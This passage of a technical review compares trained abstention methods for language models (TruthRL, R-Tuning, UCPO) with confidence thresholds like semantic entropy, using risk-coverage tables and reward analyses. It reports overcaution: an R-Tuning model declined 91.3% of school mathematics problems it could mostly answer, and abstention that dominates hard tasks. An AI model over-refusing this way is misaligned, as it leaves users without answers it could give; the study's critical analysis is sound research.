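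Any sensible way of answering fewer questions would produce some of that rise, so a fair comparison needs both methods to answer the same share of questions, here 55.0%. The threshold has to be set to match the trained model, which can't be moved up to 84.6% because it wrote no answers to the questions it declined. Wei and colleagues compared TruthRL with prompting, several kinds of supervised fine-tuning and other reinforcement-learning methods, but not with a confidence threshold.

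### Splitting the risk in two

Zhang and colleagues made the missing comparison in 2026. They tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B) on factual questions from Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. The models reasoned step by step and answered from memory. A language model graded the answers and agreed with human labels on 91% of 300 sampled outputs. Nearly all of its errors were correct answers that it marked wrong.

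The strongest score that needed no training was semantic entropy. Zhang and colleagues computed it from ten extra answers per question as

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of those answers with meaning $c$. Ten answers that all mean Paris give an entropy of 0, nine for Paris and one for Lyon give 0.33, and an even split gives 0.69. The system answers when the entropy is low enough. A model that makes the same mistake every time also gets an entropy of 0, so this score can't catch consistent errors.

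Zhang and colleagues then split the risk at a given coverage into parts. Let $r_0$ be the share of questions that the starting model gets wrong when it answers everything, and $c$ the coverage. Then

$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

$G_{\text{ans}}$, the answering ability, is the number of wrong answers the method corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, divided by the number of answers shown. $G_{\text{dis}}$, the distinguishing ability, is the share of withheld questions that the starting model had got wrong. The formula follows from counting errors, since an error can disappear only if the method corrects it or withholds it.

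On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 trained with TruthRL answered 72.7% of the questions with a risk of 16.2%. At the same coverage, a semantic-entropy threshold on the untrained model had a risk of 22.1%. Both calculations start from $r_0/c$, which is 54.7% at this coverage. Of the questions TruthRL withheld, 86.2% would have been answered wrongly, so withholding removes 32.4 points. For the threshold, 86.8% would have been answered wrongly, which removes 32.6 points. TruthRL's better answers remove another 6.1 points, while the threshold leaves the answers unchanged.

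The table shows risks at TruthRL's coverage, averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset. Zhang and colleagues report the risks for semantic entropy and TruthRL. The other three risks follow from their formula.

| Method | Withheld questions that were wrong | Answering ability | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding at random | about 55% | 0 | about 55% |
| Mean log-probability of the answer | 59.5% | 0 | about 54% |
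| P(True) | 74.8% | 0 | about 38% |
| Semantic entropy | 84.6% | 0 | 31.3% |
| TruthRL | 84.3% | 5.1% | 26.9% |

Trained abstention beat the plain probability score, the closest method here to MaxProb. Semantic entropy beat that score by almost as much without changing the model. TruthRL was no better than semantic entropy at picking out wrong answers. It led by 4.4 points because its better answers added about 5 points, while its slightly worse choices about which answers to withhold lost it 0.7 points.

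The log-probability score was hardly better than chance, and slightly worse than chance for both Qwen models on PopQA. This is surprising because sequence probability worked well on short answers in the study by Stacey and colleagues. The step-by-step reasoning is a likely reason. Zhang and colleagues average the probabilities of only the words in the final answer, and the reasoning before it has usually settled on that answer already, so the words are probable whether the answer is right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it suggests that the baseline was unusually weak in this set-up.

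### Accuracy first, then a threshold

If learned abstention's remaining advantage comes from better answers, a threshold should match it when applied to a model that answers equally well. Zhang and colleagues trained each model with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, which gave it no reason to abstain, and then put a threshold on a confidence score. One of the scores came from a probe fitted to the accuracy-trained model's own right and wrong answers. They call this method Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select.

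They compared it with TruthRL, R-Tuning and the method in *UCPO* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which adjusts the reward for abstaining during training. The table gives mean risk in per cent. Each row compares all systems at the coverage of the trained model named on the left.

| Model trained to abstain | Its own risk | Untrained model, semantic entropy | Untrained model, probe | Accuracy-trained model, semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained model, probe |
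|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 23.6 | 24.8 | 22.8 | 20.9 |
| UCPO | 32.0 | 24.6 | 26.1 | 25.5 | 22.6 |
| TruthRL | 26.9 | 31.3 | 31.5 | 27.4 | 26.0 |

A threshold on the untrained model's semantic entropy had lower risk than R-Tuning in all nine settings. TruthRL beat the same threshold in eight of the nine, so the answer depends on the kind of abstention training.

The accuracy-trained model with a probe (last column) has the lowest risk in every row, but its lead over TruthRL is small and uneven. If we include two more TruthRL models with different rewards for abstaining, it won 17 of 27 comparisons and led by 1.5 points on average across all 27. That lead comes entirely from Qwen3-8B, where it was about 5 points ahead. On the other two models, TruthRL was 0.3 points ahead. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so it is safer to call the two methods about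 equal.

Accuracy training raised accuracy in every setting, by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but with Llama it often made the confidence scores that need no labels much worse at ranking answers. The probe was less affected because Zhang and colleagues refitted it to the trained model. *Towards Better Selective Classification* had reported a similar finding for images, where the gains from a learned abstention output came mainly from a better classifier.

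A developer can also combine the two approaches by applying a threshold to TruthRL's answers. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B and a separate probe. The combination matched or beat their own recipe at low coverage on Natural Questions and PopQA, but did worse near the highest coverage it could reach. The threshold can only lower coverage, since it can't add back questions TruthRL has already declined to answer.

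None of these comparisons uses out-of-domain questions. For each model and dataset, Zhang and colleagues trained on some of the dataset's questions and tested on held-out ones. The probe was also trained and tested on the same dataset, which is the setting where probes do best.

### R-Tuning on new topics

Zhang, Diao and colleagues did test transfer. They used ParaRel, a set of questions about facts such as a person's citizenship or birthplace, training models on 15 types of fact and testing them on 16 others. The table shows results for the version of R-Tuning that replaces missed answers with "I don't know" phrases.

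| Model | Coverage, familiar types | Risk | Coverage, new types | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 44.7% | 17.2% | 40.8% | 56.0% |
| LLaMA-7B | 44.1% | 14.1% | 28.1% | 30.5% |
| LLaMA-13B | 44.0% | 12.9% | 30.2% | 23.9% |

The two larger models abstained more often on new types of fact, as they should, but not often enough to keep the risk from rising. The smallest model hardly changed how often it abstained, and more than half of its answers were wrong. An operator could not have corrected these failures with a threshold.

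The version that keeps the answers gives a graded score, so Zhang, Diao and colleagues could compare it with other methods over the whole range of coverage. They used average precision, a form of the precision–recall area. On new topics from ParaRel and from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in four of six cases. The two large gains, 77.3 against 64.1 and 77.4 against 67.4, both came with the 13-billion-parameter model. R-Tuning also beat a baseline that samples ten answers and uses the share that agree as its confidence, by 1.7 to 8.2 points in all six cases. Like the other area scores, average precision also rises with accuracy, so better answers may again explain part of these gains. The shift is also mild, because the new topics come from the same two datasets.

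The R-Tuning paper concludes that refusing is a general skill that carries over between tasks, partly because R-Tuning refused between 87% and 99% of questions with no answer, such as questions about invented animals. A model that refuses too readily would do just as well on that test. Wei and colleagues trained their own version of R-Tuning on CRAG and ran a harder test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without R-Tuning, the model got 83.0% of the problems right. With it, the model declined 91.3% of them and got most of the rest wrong.

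### TruthRL on other datasets

TruthRL transferred much better. Wei and colleagues trained it only on CRAG, then tested it on Natural Questions, HotpotQA, and MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps to answer. On GSM8K it declined to answer only 2.7% of the problems and got 84.6% right.

TruthRL's results also allow a rough comparison with thresholds, although the paper doesn't include one. The untrained Llama model answered 43.9% of Natural Questions correctly. Even if a perfect confidence score had ranked all of those correct answers first, its risk at TruthRL's coverage of 74.7% would have been (74.7 − 43.9) / 74.7, or 41.2%. The table gives the same calculation for all four datasets, without retrieved documents.

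| Test set | TruthRL's coverage | TruthRL's risk | Lowest possible risk for a threshold on the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG (training domain) | 55.0% | 29.6% | 27.1% |
| Natural Questions | 74.7% | 41.4% | 41.2% |
| HotpotQA | 52.1% | 36.3% | 34.7% |
| MuSiQue | 24.2% | 66.1% | 56.6% |

On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, TruthRL's risk comes within two points of what the untrained model would reach with a perfect confidence score, one that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. Real confidence scores fall well short of perfect, so a threshold on the untrained model would almost certainly have done worse. When the models could read retrieved documents, even a perfect score could not have matched TruthRL on Natural Questions. At 78.6% coverage, TruthRL's risk was 31.7%, while the untrained model's could not have gone below 42.9%. Training had taught the model to use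 the documents better, and this improvement also carried over to out-of-domain questions.

The fairer comparison is again with a model trained for accuracy alone. Wei and colleagues trained one by removing the separate reward for abstaining, and it answered 47.4% of Natural Questions correctly without documents. For a confidence threshold on this model to match TruthRL there, 86% of the answers it withheld would have to be wrong. On HotpotQA the figure is 85%. Semantic entropy reached 84.6% on average in Zhang and colleagues' tests, though on familiar data and with other models. A near tie is therefore plausible, but nobody has measured it.

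On MuSiQue, TruthRL cut its coverage to 24.2%. Its training reward favours answering only when the chance of being right is above one half, but two thirds of the answers it still gave were wrong. It scored −7.7, below the 0 that a system would score by never answering. The learned selector of Terven and colleagues failed in the same way on NQ-Open. Both systems became more cautious on harder questions but still overestimated their accuracy.

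### Answer rates that resist control

To change TruthRL's coverage, an operator has to retrain it with a different reward for abstaining. By the formula above, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is at least 75% if the reward is 0.5, but at least 25% if the reward is −0.5, so coverage should differ widely. Zhang and colleagues trained all three versions, and in eight of nine settings their coverages were within 5 points of each other. With Qwen2.5 on PopQA, lowering the reward for abstaining even reduced coverage, from 23.2% to 19.5%.

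They then tried abstention rewards close to −1. At exactly −1, where abstaining is penalized as much as a mistake, Qwen2.5 answered nearly everything. At −0.9, the model should still answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds 5%, but coverage fell abruptly and stayed in the same narrow range for every higher reward.

Wei and colleagues got a different result on CRAG with retrieved documents. As the reward rose from −0.5 to 0 to 0.5, coverage fell from 84.6% to 76.0% to 66.3% and risk fell from 31.8% to 25.5% to 23.8%, which is the trade-off one would hope for. The documents may explain the difference, but neither study tests this.

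Zeng and colleagues attribute the problem to how training compares responses within a group. With rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0.8 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, a group of seven right answers and one abstention averages 0.975. Abstaining earns less than that, so training makes it less likely, even if the model is sometimes wrong on such questions. A group of seven wrong answers and one abstention averages only 0.1, so training makes abstention much more likely. Abstention therefore tends to disappear on easy tasks and dominate on hard ones. In their experiments with fixed rewards, Qwen3-8B almost never abstained on mathematics, while Llama-3.1-8B came to abstain on nearly every problem when the reward for abstaining was 0.5 or more.

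UCPO compares right and wrong answers only with each other and sets the incentive for abstaining separately, based on the mix of responses in the group. The incentive is large when mistakes outnumber abstentions and negative when the model abstains on questions it can usually answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a hard multiple-choice test that was apparently not part of the training data, UCPO raised Llama's accuracy on answered questions from 22.6% to 36.0%. But a combined score that also accounts for the right answers lost by abstaining fell from 22.6 to 17.2. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, UCPO's coverage still varied oddly. Qwen2.5 answered 14.7% of Natural Questions but 36.7% of the much harder PopQA, where its risk was 61.4%.

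Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trace the collapse to the training mathematics itself. A simplified model with one adjustable number $v$ shows the idea. Let the model answer with probability $\sigma = 1/(1+e^{-v})$, and let $g$ be the average reward for answering. Training moves $v$ in proportion to

$$\sigma(1-\sigma)\,g \;-\; \beta\,\sigma(1-\sigma)(v - v_0)$$

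The first term is the reward signal. The second comes from the KL penalty, which is standard in such training and discourages the model from drifting from its starting point $v_0$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. Both terms contain the factor $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which shrinks to nearly zero once the model rarely answers.

Suppose the model starts at $v_0 = 2$, where it answers 88% of the time. The factor multiplying $\beta$ in the penalty is 0.5 when that rate has fallen to 50%, but 0.02 when it has fallen to 0.25%. At the lower rate, neither the reward for right answers nor the penalty can bring the model back. Che and colleagues also show that analyses underestimate the danger when they replace the KL penalty with a simple penalty on changes to the weights, because that penalty keeps growing as the weights move further from where they started.

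Their theorem concerns models whose average training reward starts below zero, which under TruthRL's rewards means models that are wrong more often than right. Five of Zhang and colleagues' nine settings meet this condition, and one would expect unfamiliar or difficult domains to meet it too.

### Four training recipes and one selector

Terven and colleagues compared abstention training with a learned selector on familiar and unfamiliar questions. They trained Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA using four reinforcement learning recipes. The prompt specified how confident the model had to be before answering, and in three of the recipes the penalty for a wrong answer rose with the required confidence. The recipes also differed in how many responses training compared at once and in whether each question appeared with one confidence requirement or three.

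No recipe was reliably better than another. The largest average difference was between tying the penalty to the requirement and keeping it fixed, with a 99% interval from −0.022 to 0.084. On the same score, the selector led P(True) by 0.018. Training the twelve models took 23.7 hours, compared with 1.9 hours for the three selectors.

The requirement also had little effect on the models. Raising it from 65% to 85% lowered coverage on TriviaQA by 2.0 points when the penalty changed with it and by 2.2 points when the penalty was fixed, so the small effect came from the wording of the prompt. Terven and colleagues explain the penalty's lack of effect with an argument similar to that of Che and colleagues. If all eight sampled responses to a question are answers, a higher penalty lowers every reward by the same amount. Training uses only differences from the average reward, so the penalty cancels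 out.

The table compares systems on the 200-question panels from the selector's threshold test, with a required chance of 75%.

| System | TriviaQA: coverage | TriviaQA: risk | NQ-Open: coverage | NQ-Open: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of four, one requirement | 28.2% | 30.2% | 13.2% | 46.8% |
| Groups of eight, one requirement | 33.8% | 29.6% | 13.7% | 46.3% |
| Groups of eight, three requirements | 30.3% | 27.5% | 10.8% | 41.5% |
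| The same, with a fixed penalty | 47.5% | 32.3% | 24.5% | 51.7% |
| P(True) threshold | 23.5% | 17.0% | 6.5% | 69.2% |
| Learned selector | 33.5% | 10.9% | 10.5% | 34.9% |

On TriviaQA, the familiar dataset, the trained models do worse than both thresholds. At about 34% coverage, the second recipe had a risk of 29.6% and the selector 10.9%. Even P(True), with a lower requirement, answered 41.0% of the questions at a risk of 23.2%.

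On NQ-Open the order changes. A stricter requirement did not help P(True), which answered 23.0% of the questions at a risk of 63.0%. All four recipes did better. The third recipe and the selector answered almost the same share, with risks of 41.5% and 34.9%, but each answered only about 21 questions per training run, too few for that gap to mean much. Both kinds of training therefore beat the model's own check of its answers on unfamiliar questions, but the panel is too small to rank them. Terven and colleagues did not test semantic entropy, the untrained score that came closest to TruthRL on familiar data.
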